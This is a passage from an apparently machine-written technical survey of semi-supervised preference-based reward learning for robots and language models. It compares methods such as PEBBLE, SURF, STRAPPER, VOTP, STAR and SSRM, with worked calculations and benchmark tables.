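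The study was mainly about language-model agents that write their own semi-supervised training programs. The agents' best programs beat the best human-designed method in eight of the twelve settings, but picking those programs without labels was just as hard. Training on half the labels and using the other half to choose a program sometimes helped. When the second half was picked at random, this raised accuracy by 26 points on the eye scans and by 10 on judging distances from a car, but lowered it by one to six points on the other four datasets. On two further tasks, detecting fish and antelope, agents without unlabelled data did about as well as agents with it.

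### Conditions for using consistency elsewhere

The first step in applying these methods to another kind of data is to have people judge a sample of altered examples to check that the alterations keep the label. If 300 random alterations all leave the label unchanged, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of alterations change it. The share μ in the theorem is harder to estimate, because an input counts towards it if even one of its possible alterations changes the label. The check is especially important for preference pairs, because a small change can reverse which option is better.

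The alterations also have to be strong enough to connect examples that look different. Nobody can count the components of a real dataset, so the practical test is whether stronger alterations improve accuracy on held-out labelled examples.

The starting model should be right about most examples in every class and in every recognisable group within a class. A model can have high average accuracy and still give wrong pseudo-labels to most of a group, such as the white cats. In reward learning, the group might be all the answers of a certain length or style.

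The labelled and unlabelled examples should come from the same source. Oliver and colleagues recommend semi-supervised learning mainly when the labelled examples are a random sample of the unlabelled pool and no good labelled dataset exists for a similar task. Such a sample is difficult to get in reinforcement learning, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and early comparisons may be of little use for judging what it does later.

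Finally, testing whether the unlabelled data helps requires holding out some labels. The fair baseline is a model trained only on labelled data, starting from the same pretrained model and given as much tuning. When labels are too scarce for this comparison, there is no reliable way to tell whether the unlabelled data helped or hurt.

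## Learning rewards for simulated robots from few comparisons

Park and colleagues' method, SURF, adapts FixMatch to pairs of segments from a simulated robot's behaviour. It replaces the step that fits the reward model in a training loop called PEBBLE.

### The PEBBLE loop

Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's behaviour and then discard it. Such algorithms cope well with a reward function that keeps changing, as a learned one does, but they need a great deal of behaviour. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, used an off-policy algorithm instead, soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past behaviour in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes them. The loop runs as follows:

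1. Before anyone compares anything, the agent explores for 10,000 steps. Its only reward at this stage is for reaching states far from those already in the buffer, so the first clips show varied behaviour instead of aimless twitching.
2. At fixed intervals, the program picks pairs of segments from the buffer and asks a teacher which is better.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
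4. The updated reward model assigns a new reward to every step in the buffer.
5. SAC trains the policy on these rewards while the agent adds new behaviour to the buffer, until the next round of comparisons.

In separate tests of the parts on a four-legged robot, recomputing the rewards in step 4 improved the results a lot, and the early exploration improved them further. Asking about pairs on which three separately trained reward models disagreed also helped, although it brought no extra gain on two simpler robots. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in all three locomotion tasks.

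Most of these comparisons came from a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. The agent never receives the true reward, but researchers can use it to measure how well the agent has learned. Scripted teachers answer instantly and cost nothing, which makes it practical to repeat an experiment many times.

Lee and colleagues also judged behaviors themselves, teaching a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged one to wave a front leg with 200. They also found a flaw in the benchmark's official reward for walking. An agent trained on that reward got the maximum score while using only one of its two legs, whereas training on 200 human comparisons produced a more natural walk. A scripted teacher bases its choices on the official reward, so it would have rated the one-legged walk as highly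 as a normal one.

### Earlier semi-supervised rewards

Researchers had already used unlabelled behaviour to learn rewards, though not from comparisons. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings without acting during training. They had about 8,000 recorded episodes of a simulated robot arm for each of four tasks, such as putting an object into a box, but only 181 to 371 per task were labelled as successful.

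The method starts with crude labels. Each known success gets a reward of 0 up to a certain time and 1 after it, and every unlabelled episode gets 0 throughout, even though some of those episodes also succeeded. The method then splits the data in half, trains a reward model on each half, and has each model relabel the other half. Repeating this several times refines the labels. This is a form of self-training without a consistency penalty, and the split stops a model from overfitting to its own labels.

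Policies trained on the refined rewards were consistently among the best of those that used only the known successes, and on several tasks they performed almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Policies that directly imitated the successful episodes scored only between one third and two thirds as high as those trained on the true reward.

### How SURF fits the reward model

SURF leaves the rest of the PEBBLE loop alone. Each update of the reward model goes through these steps:

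1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled pairs.
2. For each unlabelled pair, compute the predicted preference from the full segments, which are 60 steps long. The segment with the higher predicted total becomes the pseudo-label's winner.
3. Ignore the pair unless the winner's probability is above a threshold τ.
4. Pick a random length between 45 and 55 steps and crop both segments of the pair to that length, starting each crop at its own random point. Do the same to the labelled pairs.
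5. Compute the Bradley-Terry loss on the cropped pairs and update the model.

Writing ℓ for that loss and c(A) and c(B) for the cropped segments, the objective is

L = average of ℓ(c(A), c(B), y) over labelled pairs + λ × average of 1[max(P, 1 − P) > τ] × ℓ(c(A), c(B), ŷ) over unlabelled pairs

where y is the teacher's answer, ŷ is the pseudo-label, P is the predicted probability that A is better than B, and λ is 1 in the main experiments. The two crops in a pair need the same length because the formula compares totals, and a longer segment would gain or lose reward merely by being longer.

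The first term uses cropping as ordinary data augmentation for labelled examples. As in FixMatch, the second term uses the hard pseudo-label ŷ for self-training and cropping for consistency.

The teacher and the pseudo-labels cover different parts of the data. Like PEBBLE, SURF sends the teacher pairs on which its three reward models disagree. It draws the unlabelled pairs at random from the buffer, and the threshold keeps only those with a clear predicted winner. The labelled pairs are therefore not the random sample of the pool that Oliver and colleagues recommend for semi-supervised learning. However, the loop has a safeguard that image classification lacks. If the reward model wrongly assigns high reward to some behaviour, the agent will start to produce more of it, and the teacher may see it in a later round.

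### What the threshold means for a sum of rewards

A probability of 0.99 requires the two reward totals to differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. Over 60 steps, that is an average of 0.077 per step. SURF's reward model limits each reward to between −1 and 1, so the rewards for two steps can differ by at most 2. A pair therefore reaches the threshold when the average difference is about 4% of this maximum.

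If the difference is spread evenly over the segments, cropping both to 45 steps removes a quarter of it, leaving a total difference of 3.4 and a probability of 0.969. The table gives the same calculation for the four thresholds Park and colleagues tested.

| Threshold | Total difference needed | Difference per step | Probability after cropping to 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.049 | 0.901 |
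| 0.97 | 3.5 | 0.058 | 0.931 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.077 | 0.969 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.115 | 0.994 |

With the threshold at 0.99, a pair that only just passes has a loss of 0.010 for the full segments and 0.031 for the crops, and the gradient that widens the reward difference is also about three times as large for the crops. But the model still gives each step the same reward, so it is not inconsistent in any useful sense. Its prediction is less certain only because the crops have fewer steps to add up. In this case, cropping only strengthens the self-training and increases the reward difference per step, which cannot grow indefinitely because rewards are limited to between −1 and 1.

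Cropping has a different effect when the reward is concentrated in a few steps. Suppose the whole difference of 4.6 comes from the last 15 steps, in which one robot opens a door and the other does not. If both crops keep only the first 45 steps, the predicted probability drops to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. To lower the loss, the model has to learn to use something in the earlier steps that distinguishes the robots, such as a hand moving towards the handle. This is similar to the example of a car with hidden wheels in the theory of FixMatch. Learning from the earlier movement helps if that movement leads to success, but a crop can also remove the steps that made one segment better, so that the other segment is better in the steps that remain.

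Park and colleagues suggest that the best threshold may be higher than FixMatch's because there are only two classes. Summing the rewards over 60 steps is probably another reason, since small errors in the same direction can add up to a confident but wrong prediction.

### Results with a scripted teacher

The experiments covered six manipulation tasks from Meta-world, which simulates a robot arm, and three locomotion tasks from DeepMind Control, which simulates bodies learning to move. A scripted teacher answered every query, and each result is the average of five runs. The budgets varied by task, from 100 to 1,000 comparisons for locomotion and from 400 to 10,000 for manipulation.

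With the same number of comparisons, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all the tasks, and on four of the six manipulation tasks it matched SAC trained on the true reward. On Window Open, one of those four, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match SAC. PEBBLE was far behind with 400, and Park and colleagues say it needs 2,500 to reach that level. Contractors in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, 400 comparisons would take 20 to 35 minutes and 2,500 would take two to three and a half hours.

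The 2,500 figure comes from the PEBBLE paper, whose experiments also used a different rule to choose queries. If fewer than 2,500 would have been enough for PEBBLE, the saving is less than sixfold. The comparison at 400 is more reliable because Park and colleagues ran both methods themselves.

They then tested SURF's components on Walker, the two-legged robot, with 100 comparisons. Pseudo-labels alone improved PEBBLE considerably. Cropping the labelled pairs alone also helped, and the combination did best. The pattern was the same on Window Open with 400 comparisons and on Hammer, a nail-driving task, with 10,000. On Walker, SURF improved on PEBBLE at every budget from 50 to 400 comparisons, most of all at 50 and 100.

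These tests show that self-training helps by itself, but they do not isolate the effect of consistency. Adding cropping to the pseudo-labels introduces a consistency requirement, augments the labelled pairs and strengthens the self-training at the same time. Separating these effects would require testing a version that uses the predicted probability as a soft target, and perhaps another that compares average rewards per step so that crop length has no effect.

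Cropping did better than two other alterations, again on Walker with 100 comparisons:

- Amplitude scaling multiplies every state in a segment by one random number between 0.8 and 1.2. It improved PEBBLE, but less than cropping did.
- Gaussian noise adds the same random vector to every state in a segment. It made PEBBLE worse, possibly because the reward model then had to learn from badly distorted inputs.

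Neither alteration improved results when combined with cropping. These runs used no pseudo-labels, so they measure how much each alteration helps with labelled pairs, not how much it helps with consistency on unlabelled ones. In a related test, widening the range of crop lengths from 5 steps either side of the middle length to 10 or 20 made little difference, although 20 did slightly worse than 10.

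The threshold mattered little between 0.97 and 0.999, but performance was poor at 0.95. Of the settings, the weight λ had the largest effect, and the researchers note that more tuning might have improved their results. They set the threshold to 0.999 for Window Open, Cheetah and another manipulation task, and to 0.99 for the other tasks. With real human judges, there is no true reward to guide such choices.

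SURF also worked when the reward model received 84 by 84 pixel images instead of exact positions and speeds. On Walker, 200 comparisons gave about the same performance as the true reward. However, the researchers had to adjust the method for images. They used one unlabelled pair per labelled pair instead of four, and on two of the three robots they cut λ to 0.1 and shortened the segments by only two to six steps. As a result, the unlabelled pairs influenced the reward model much less.

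### Independent runs

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used PEBBLE and SURF as baselines for their own method, running both on nine tasks with a scripted teacher. The table gives the final results with 95% confidence intervals over five runs. The first four tasks are scored out of 1,000, and the other five by success rate.

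| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 ± 136 | 83 ± 45 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 ± 100 | 202 ± 95 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 ± 68 | 643 ± 84 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 ± 229 | 551 ± 211 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% ± 14 | 0% ± 0 |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42% ± 34 | 20% ± 35 |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38% ± 30 | 70% ± 32 |
| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4% ± 7 | 20% ± 35 |
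| Window-open | 200 | 34% ± 37 | 14% ± 20 |

SURF is ahead on five tasks and behind on four, and the intervals overlap on all nine. On Walker with 100 comparisons, where Park and colleagues found a clear improvement, the difference is only 28 points.

Muslimani and Taylor did not replicate the original experiments exactly. They started every method with 50,000 steps of random behaviour, set SURF's threshold to 0.99 on all tasks, and used fewer comparisons on some tasks, such as 200 instead of 400 on Window Open. Their reward models for PEBBLE and SURF also had no upper limit on the reward, so pseudo-labels could have increased the scale of the rewards more than in the original. The results suggest that SURF's advantage depends on such details, and five runs are too few to measure that advantage when the runs differ this much.

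Their own method, SDP, uses unlabelled behaviour more simply. It gives every step of the random behaviour the lowest possible reward and trains the reward model on those labels before the teacher's first comparison. Adding SDP to SURF raised the average final result on eight of the nine tasks, for example from 14% to 66% on Window Open and from 202 to 436 on Walker. Assuming that random behaviour is bad thus helped more here than SURF's confident pseudo-labels. The labelled behaviour does have to be bad, though, and the method failed when the researchers gave an expert agent's behaviour the same labels.

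A rough guess at the reward can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) started from a simple reward, either written by a person or the language model GPT-5 or learned from demonstrations, and used comparisons only to learn a correction to it. This made PEBBLE and SURF learn faster. For a robot arm, the starting reward can be as simple as the negative sum of two distances, from the hand to the object and from the object to its goal.

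### When the teacher makes mistakes

The scripted teacher used to test SURF never answers wrongly, but people sometimes do. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, human comparisons on most games worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of scripted ones, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones. On Qbert, the agent failed to complete the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) gives around 25% as a realistic rate of disagreement between human labellers. *B-Pref* tested preference-learning methods with several kinds of simulated teacher and found that the methods often do badly when the teacher can give wrong answers.

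Self-training can spread such mistakes to similar pairs, and SURF draws four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) ran several methods with a scripted teacher and reversed some of its answers. The table shows the average final score when they randomly chose which answers to reverse.

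| Share of answers reversed | Walker, PEBBLE | Walker, SURF | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Cheetah, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 864 | 716 | 635 | 396 |
| 20% | 563 | 424 | 584 | 340 |
| 30% | 535 | 93 | 466 | 201 |
| 40% | 127 | 46 | 234 | 71 |

SURF scored lower than PEBBLE in every row. Across the wider set of tests on Cheetah, it was often the worst of four methods, and the researchers suggest that its pseudo-labels amplify the teacher's errors. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it, because they start at a 10% error rate and part of the gap might exist even with perfect answers. However, Muslimani and Taylor found SURF slightly ahead on both robots when the answers were perfect.

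People are also more likely to confuse segments that look alike than to make mistakes at random. Li and colleagues reversed 20% of the answers. When they concentrated these errors on similar segments, SURF's score on Walker fell from 424 to 155, while PEBBLE's rose from 563 to 593. This is consistent with wrong answers spreading through groups of similar pairs, but on Cheetah the same change reduced SURF's score only from 340 to 299.

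The overall error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent will learn. In another of their tests, which did not include SURF, a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balanced on a cart and was wrong 46% of the time. An agent still learned the task fairly well from its answers, while one trained with the same share of random errors failed completely. The model mostly erred when the pole stood at nearly the same angle in the images, where a wrong answer does little harm.

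### When people do not add up rewards

Scripted teachers also share the reward model's assumption that preferences between segments depend on their total reward. Suppose one segment shows a robot standing still beside its goal, and another shows a robot walking straight towards the goal from far away. If the reward is higher near the goal, the first segment has the higher total, but a person might well prefer the second.

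*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge by regret, or how far a segment's behaviour falls short of the best possible. Its simulations generated preferences with either the regret model or the total-reward model, then fitted the same model to those preferences. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in more tasks than the total-reward model at every dataset size. If people do judge by regret, SURF could assign wrong pseudo-labels with high confidence to pairs like the two robots above, and a benchmark whose teacher adds up rewards would not reveal these errors.

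Tests with scripted teachers don't show how hard a comparison is for people, either. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, chose pairs in which the robots move clearly and in different directions, partly to make them easier for people to judge. The method, which also changes how the agent explores, raised PEBBLE's average success rate on six simulated tasks from 53% to 86%. Every pair is equally easy for the scripted teacher used in these tests, so the figures leave out any benefit from fewer human mistakes. SURF was not among the five methods compared.

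Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors. They list SURF among those that had not. In their own study, 16 people trained agents to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart, using 40 or 48 comparisons per agent. SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in either the final score or the speed of learning, but the study did not include SURF. Each session took an hour to an hour and a half, though each clip lasted about two seconds.

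## When a small change reverses the preference

SURF crops segments on the assumption that removing a few steps from each won't change which one a judge prefers. Kang, He and colleagues (2023) object in *STRAPPER* that small changes can reverse a preference. They describe a "similarity trap", in which two nearly identical segments should get opposite labels because one of them contains a fatal step.

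One example compares three segments of a self-driving car's driving. In the first, the car drives straight and avoids a pedestrian. The second is almost the same, but the car hits the pedestrian. In the third, the car drives crookedly but hits nobody. People prefer the first segment to the third, but the third to the second, however smoothly the car drove before the accident.

### How a crop reverses a label

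Suppose the four steps of segment A have true rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −5, and those of segment B are all 0. The totals are −2 and 0, so B is better, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.88 that B is preferred. If a crop keeps only the first three steps of each segment, the totals become 3 and 0, and the formula gives a probability of 0.95 that A is preferred.

A method that keeps the original label trains the reward model to favor B on the cropped pair. Even a reward model that scores every step correctly has a loss of 3.05 on this pair, and training can reduce this loss by lowering the rewards for A's three good steps. A confidence threshold does not help, because worse accidents produce more confident labels. If the fatal step has a reward of −8, the model assigns a probability of 0.993 to B being preferred, which passes a threshold of 0.99, but the crop still reverses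 the correct preference.

A small change that reverses the preference breaks the separation assumption of Wei, Shen and colleagues. If crops could reverse the preference in 10% of pairs, their bound on the error would rise by 24 percentage points, using the expansion factor of 6 from the earlier example.

Kang and colleagues describe a second difficulty, when the two similar segments are paired with each other. A teacher model that has not learned to recognise the fatal step gives each segment a probability of about 0.5 of being preferred, and a student trained on that label learns to ignore the step too. SURF would discard such a pair because it limits each reward to between −1 and 1. Two segments that differ in a single step therefore have totals at most 2 apart, so the predicted probability is at most 0.88, which is below every threshold that Park and colleagues tested.

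### What an alteration can reach

The consistency penalty compares a pair of segments only with an altered version of the same pair, so the car example does not by itself show that consistency training fails. The safe drive and the fatal one are separate segments, which the penalty would compare only if an alteration turned one into the other. A single alteration can reverse a label directly only if it introduces the fatal difference, though small alterations could add up if the data contained a chain of segments leading gradually from one drive to the other.

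Cropping a segment can reverse the preference. SURF keeps 45 to 55 of 60 steps, so a randomly chosen step has about a one-in-six chance of being removed. The middle 30 steps always remain, but the last step is removed in about nine crops out of ten, so an accident at the very end of a segment is the worst case.

Most of Kang and colleagues' comparisons used a much milder alteration, which multiplied the numbers describing the robot's state by a random factor between 0.995 and 1.005. If the gripper is 10 centimetres from a door handle, this changes the distance by at most half a millimetre. A change this small could reverse a label only if the two segments were almost equally good or the true reward changed abruptly within that half-millimetre.

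Whether a small change reverses a preference depends on how much the true reward varies over the range of the alteration, compared with the difference in reward between the two segments. Kang and colleagues argue that reversals are likely because a segment contains far fewer numbers than an image, but the number of inputs alone does not determine this.

They infer the problem from how well agents did on different tasks, and do not report how often any alteration reverses a label. They could have measured this directly, since a scripted teacher can add up the true rewards of a cropped segment as easily as those of a full one.

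### Four methods on the same tasks

The experiments added four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE, with a perfect scripted teacher and three runs per method. The methods were FixMatch, pseudo-labelling without scaling the states, plain consistency, and Noisy Student. Plain consistency used no pseudo-labels and penalised the squared difference between the predictions for two scaled versions of a pair. Noisy Student is self-training that adds noise only when training the student.

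On two locomotion tasks, with 100 and 1,000 comparisons, all four methods outperformed PEBBLE, and the three that use consistency matched or outperformed pseudo-labelling. On two manipulation tasks, with 400 and 2,000 comparisons, those three did poorly. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity trap, reasoning that a robot arm has to handle objects precisely, so small differences can cause serious mistakes.

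The explanation is plausible for manipulation in general but fits this experiment badly. The experiment scales states by at most 0.5%, so FixMatch trains on almost the same inputs as pseudo-labelling. If the two methods perform very differently, chance or some other implementation detail is a more likely cause than reversed labels. Three runs are also few, given how widely SURF's results varied over five runs in Muslimani and Taylor's tests.

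Park and colleagues' results also count against the explanation. Cropping alters segments much more than this scaling does, yet it improved PEBBLE on Window Open and Hammer, both manipulation tasks. Cropping may have been harmless there because a scripted teacher adds up rewards. A person can reject a whole drive because of one accident, but a single step decides the scripted teacher's comparison only if its reward outweighs all the others.

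### Peer regularisation

STRAPPER adds a term intended to counteract the trap. A teacher model labels the unlabelled pairs with its predicted probabilities, and a student trains on these together with the real comparisons. With ℓ for the usual Bradley-Terry loss, the student minimises

L = average of ℓ(P_n, y_n) − average of ℓ(P_i, y_j)

Here P_n is the student's prediction for pair n and y_n is that pair's label or pseudo-label. In the second term, i and j are two pairs drawn independently at random, so the label is unrelated to the prediction. Subtracting this term penalises the student for agreeing with irrelevant labels.

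The effect is easiest to see if the order within pairs is random, so that the labels average one half. Write Δ for the predicted reward gap R(A) − R(B), and y for the label's probability that A is better. The logarithms then cancel, and the expected loss for a pair becomes

−(y − ½) × Δ

With the ordinary loss, the gradient that widens the gap shrinks as the prediction improves and is nearly zero at a probability of 0.99, but adding the peer term stops it from shrinking. If y is 1, the loss keeps falling by half a point for every point added to the gap. If y is 0.6, the loss falls more slowly, but still no finite gap minimizes it. Kang and colleagues cite a theorem that the best solution cannot give both options a positive probability, whereas finite rewards always do. The gap therefore keeps growing until the reward reaches its limits or training ends.

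This confidence is expected to help separate near-identical segments that the teacher labels 0.5. But the formula does not separate them when the label y is exactly 0.5. If y is 0.51, the gap slowly grows in favour of whichever segment the teacher already prefers, even if that preference is wrong.

The term does make sense as protection against random errors. Liu and Guo developed it in *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) for learning from wrong labels without knowing how many are wrong. If 20% of all labels are reversed at random, the expected value of y − ½ keeps its sign and shrinks to 60% of its correct value, so the push is weaker but in the same direction. *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) adds the intuition that models often become less confident when they fit wrong labels, so encouraging confidence discourages them from fitting those labels.

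Liu and Guo's guarantee assumes that the error rate depends only on the true label, not the input. The similarity trap would violate this assumption because its errors would fall mostly on near-identical pairs. If most labels in such a group were wrong, y − ½ would have the wrong sign, and the peer term would make the model confidently wrong. Kang and colleagues say the noise comes from the training process and is therefore independent of the data, which is hard to reconcile with a trap that affects one kind of pair.

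*A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) describes a later version of the loss with an adjustable weight on the subtracted term. STRAPPER's formula has no such weight. A weight below 1 would give sufficiently uncertain pseudo-labels a finite target.

STRAPPER matched or outperformed SURF and PEBBLE on four manipulation tasks, but adding the peer term lowered performance on locomotion. Kang and colleagues suggest that the trap matters little in locomotion and that the term made the agent explore less. The manipulation results do not isolate the effect of the peer term, because both the alteration and the loss differed. STRAPPER used SURF's cropping in these runs, whereas the consistency methods that had done poorly used scaling.

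### Teachers that make mistakes

Kang and colleagues also tested STRAPPER with imperfect scripted teachers, on Walker only. One teacher chose at random more often when the totals were close, and another gave more weight to later steps of a segment. Others reversed some answers, skipped pairs in which neither segment showed the desired behaviour, or called similar segments equally good.

As these faults grew stronger, PEBBLE's performance dropped sharply, and pseudo-labelling, plain consistency and Noisy Student were unstable. STRAPPER did better than all four. PEBBLE lost more performance when the teacher answered fewer queries than it did from the noise, and STRAPPER reduced that loss too.

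Walker is a locomotion task, and on tasks of this kind the peer term reduced performance when the teacher was perfect. The term therefore seems to help with wrong answers, as Liu and Guo designed it to, whether or not similar segments are a problem. These tests cover only one robot, and simulated mistakes may not resemble human ones.

### Labels from video similarity

A later method, VOTP, relies on similarity between segments even more than cropping does. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to work with recorded behaviour and as few as ten labelled pairs. Its pseudo-labels come from S3D, a network already trained on videos of everyday human activities, rather than from the reward model. S3D turns each clip into a list of numbers, and clips that look alike get similar numbers.

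VOTP then matches labelled and unlabelled clips by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move a fixed amount of mass from one set to another. Here the cost is the distance between the clips' representations. Suppose there is one labelled pair, with winner W and loser L, and one unlabelled pair, C and D. Each clip has a mass of 0.5. If C looks more like W and D more like L, the best plan might be:

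| | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|
| From W | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From L | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The score is the product of the masses that match C with the winner and D with the loser, minus the product for the opposite match, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The largest possible value is 0.25, so the normalised score is 0.6 in favour of C. With more labelled pairs, VOTP adds up their contributions. It keeps the pseudo-label only if the score is above a threshold, which was 0.15 or 0.2 for locomotion and 0.35 to 0.45 for manipulation.

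Luu and colleagues tested this on four locomotion and four manipulation datasets with ten labelled pairs each. They pseudo-labelled pairs from pools of 10,000 for locomotion and 50,000 for manipulation. The table gives average scores over five runs. LiRE uses comparisons to build ranked lists of segments.

| Source of the reward | Locomotion score | Manipulation success |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at every step | 50.4 | 51.4% |
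| Ten labelled pairs only | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| SURF | 59.5 | 51.0% |
| LiRE | 83.2 | 64.0% |
| VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| Scripted labels for all pairs | 92.4 | 80.1% |
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |

The first row is a useful baseline because the recordings already contain a lot of good behaviour, which an agent can learn without any reward. SURF's average on manipulation is no better than this baseline, and the reward model trained on ten pairs does much worse. VOTP beats it by 16 points on manipulation and 42 on locomotion.

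VOTP assumes that segments which look alike should get similar preference labels, and this assumption fails in the similarity trap. If the safe drive is labeled better than the crooked one, VOTP would probably also label the fatal drive better than the crooked one, because the safe and fatal drives are both straight and look almost the same.

On these benchmarks the assumption mostly held. Luu and colleagues measured how often VOTP's pseudo-labels agreed with the scripted teacher on seven datasets, leaving out ties. Agreement was 90% to 99% on six of them and 67% on the seventh, Sweep Into, where a robot arm pushes a puck into a hole. The video network may not capture small differences in the puck's position, and Luu and colleagues acknowledge that precise manipulation may need better representations. Even so, VOTP succeeded in 57.6% of attempts on this task, compared with 36.0% for the reward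 model trained on ten pairs and 46.6% for zero reward.

The method also worked with human labels. The average score across seven datasets was 75.5, compared with 78.6 with scripted labels, although the score on one of the walking datasets fell from 108.1 to 90.8. With five human comparisons, a real robot arm lifted a banana in eight attempts out of ten, compared with five out of ten without pseudo-labels. With ten comparisons, it opened a drawer in seven attempts out of ten, compared with five without pseudo-labels. Ten attempts per task are too few to measure the size of the gain.

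### Limiting the reward gap

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, change the loss in the opposite direction to STRAPPER. They argue that a reward model with few labels overfits because the ordinary loss always rewards a wider gap. STAR therefore replaces the label 1 with 1 − ε and the label 0 with ε, a technique known as label smoothing. The loss is now lowest when the gap equals

log((1 − ε)/ε)

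With the usual setting of ε = 0.05, the target gap in total reward is 2.9, and a wider gap increases the loss. STAR uses no unlabelled pairs and doesn't assume that similar segments should be judged similarly. But it gives every labelled pair with a clear winner the same target, however similar the segments are. If two 50-step segments differ throughout, a difference of 0.06 per step is enough. If they differ only in one fatal step, that step must produce the whole gap. Because STAR also limits rewards to between −1 and 1, the gap in this case cannot exceed 2, so the loss pushes the two rewards towards opposite limits.

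Whether to narrow or widen the gap may depend on how many labels are wrong. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, studied label smoothing with an amount r, which for two classes is twice ε. A negative r makes labels more extreme than 0 and 1, and peer loss corresponds to the limit of very negative r. If r* is the best amount with correct labels and a share e of labels is reversed at random, the best amount becomes

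r = (r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e)

STAR's setting corresponds to r = 0.1. If that is the best value for a perfect teacher, the best value is 0 (no smoothing) for a teacher with a 5% error rate and −0.5 for one with a 20% error rate. This fits STRAPPER's results on Walker, where the peer term helped with a noisy teacher and hurt with a perfect one. It does not directly explain the gains on manipulation tasks with a perfect teacher, unless many of the pseudo-labels there were wrong.

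Bai and colleagues tested STAR on three locomotion and three manipulation tasks with a perfect scripted teacher and 100 to 4,000 comparisons. Relative to SAC trained on the true reward, STAR scored 88% on locomotion and 100% on manipulation. PEBBLE scored 70% and 36%, and SURF 55% and 31%. SURF again failed to improve on PEBBLE in another team's experiments.

Much of STAR's advantage comes from a second component, which has nothing to do with how the reward model learns. Reinforcement-learning agents tend to overestimate the future reward of actions they have rarely tried. STAR computes a more cautious estimate using only actions in the stored experience, and keeps the policy close to what that estimate recommends. The researchers tested both components separately:

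| Task | Neither | Smoothed labels only | Cautious policy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, score | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Window Open, success | 10.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Sweep Into, success | 41.6% | 51.4% | 59.7% | 81.2% |

Smoothing helped on all three tasks, though less than the cautious policy did. Even ε = 0.01 brought a noticeable gain. Larger values worked better on tasks with fewer comparisons, as one would expect if smoothing mainly prevents overfitting.

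## Training language-model reward models on unlabelled comparisons

Unlabelled pairs of answers are easy to generate, but few changes to a text preserve which answer is preferred as reliably as a small shift preserves the label of an image. Most methods for language models therefore omit the consistency penalty and rely on self-training.

### Pseudo-labelling pairs of answers

An early example is SSRM (semi-supervised reward modelling), the method of *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. It works as follows:

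1. Train a model on the labelled pairs.
2. Run it on every unlabelled pair and take the more probable winner as the pseudo-label.
3. Keep the pairs whose winner has a probability of at least 0.8.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original language model on the labelled pairs and the kept pairs together, then return to step 2.

The researchers ran three rounds, starting each from the original language model because repeated training on the same pairs tends to cause overfitting.

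SSRM's model reads the prompt and both answers, marked A and B, and predicts the letter of the better one, without scoring each answer separately. SSRM accepts pairs with a predicted probability as low as 0.8, a much less certain prediction than SURF requires. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that probability would correspond to a reward gap of 1.4.

The method has no invariance term. The researchers shuffle the order of the answers so that the model does not learn to favour one position, but they do not penalise it for changing its prediction when the order changes. In a related setting, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also keeps only confident pseudo-labels, but then adds an invariance term that requires the same prediction after a meaning-preserving change to the text.

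To test SSRM, the researchers combined eight public datasets, which together contain about 700,000 pairs, and hid most of the labels. The scores below are average accuracies on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer.

| Model | Share of labels used | Untrained | Labelled pairs only | After SSRM | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1/4 | 48.34 | 52.44 | 62.54 | 65.76 |
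| Llama3-8B | 1/16 | 51.99 | 68.83 | 84.19 | 86.21 |

SSRM closed 76% of the gap between partial and full labelling for Gemma and 88% for Llama. It also improved a language model trained on the resulting preferences. The researchers compared a Gemma reward model trained only on labelled data with one trained using SSRM. They had both label the same pairs, then trained another small model on each set of labels. GPT-4 graded the results on a ten-point scale. The scores were low, but rose from 1.41 before this training to 1.76 with the labelled-only version and 2.29 with the SSRM version.

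### What the unlabelled pairs replaced
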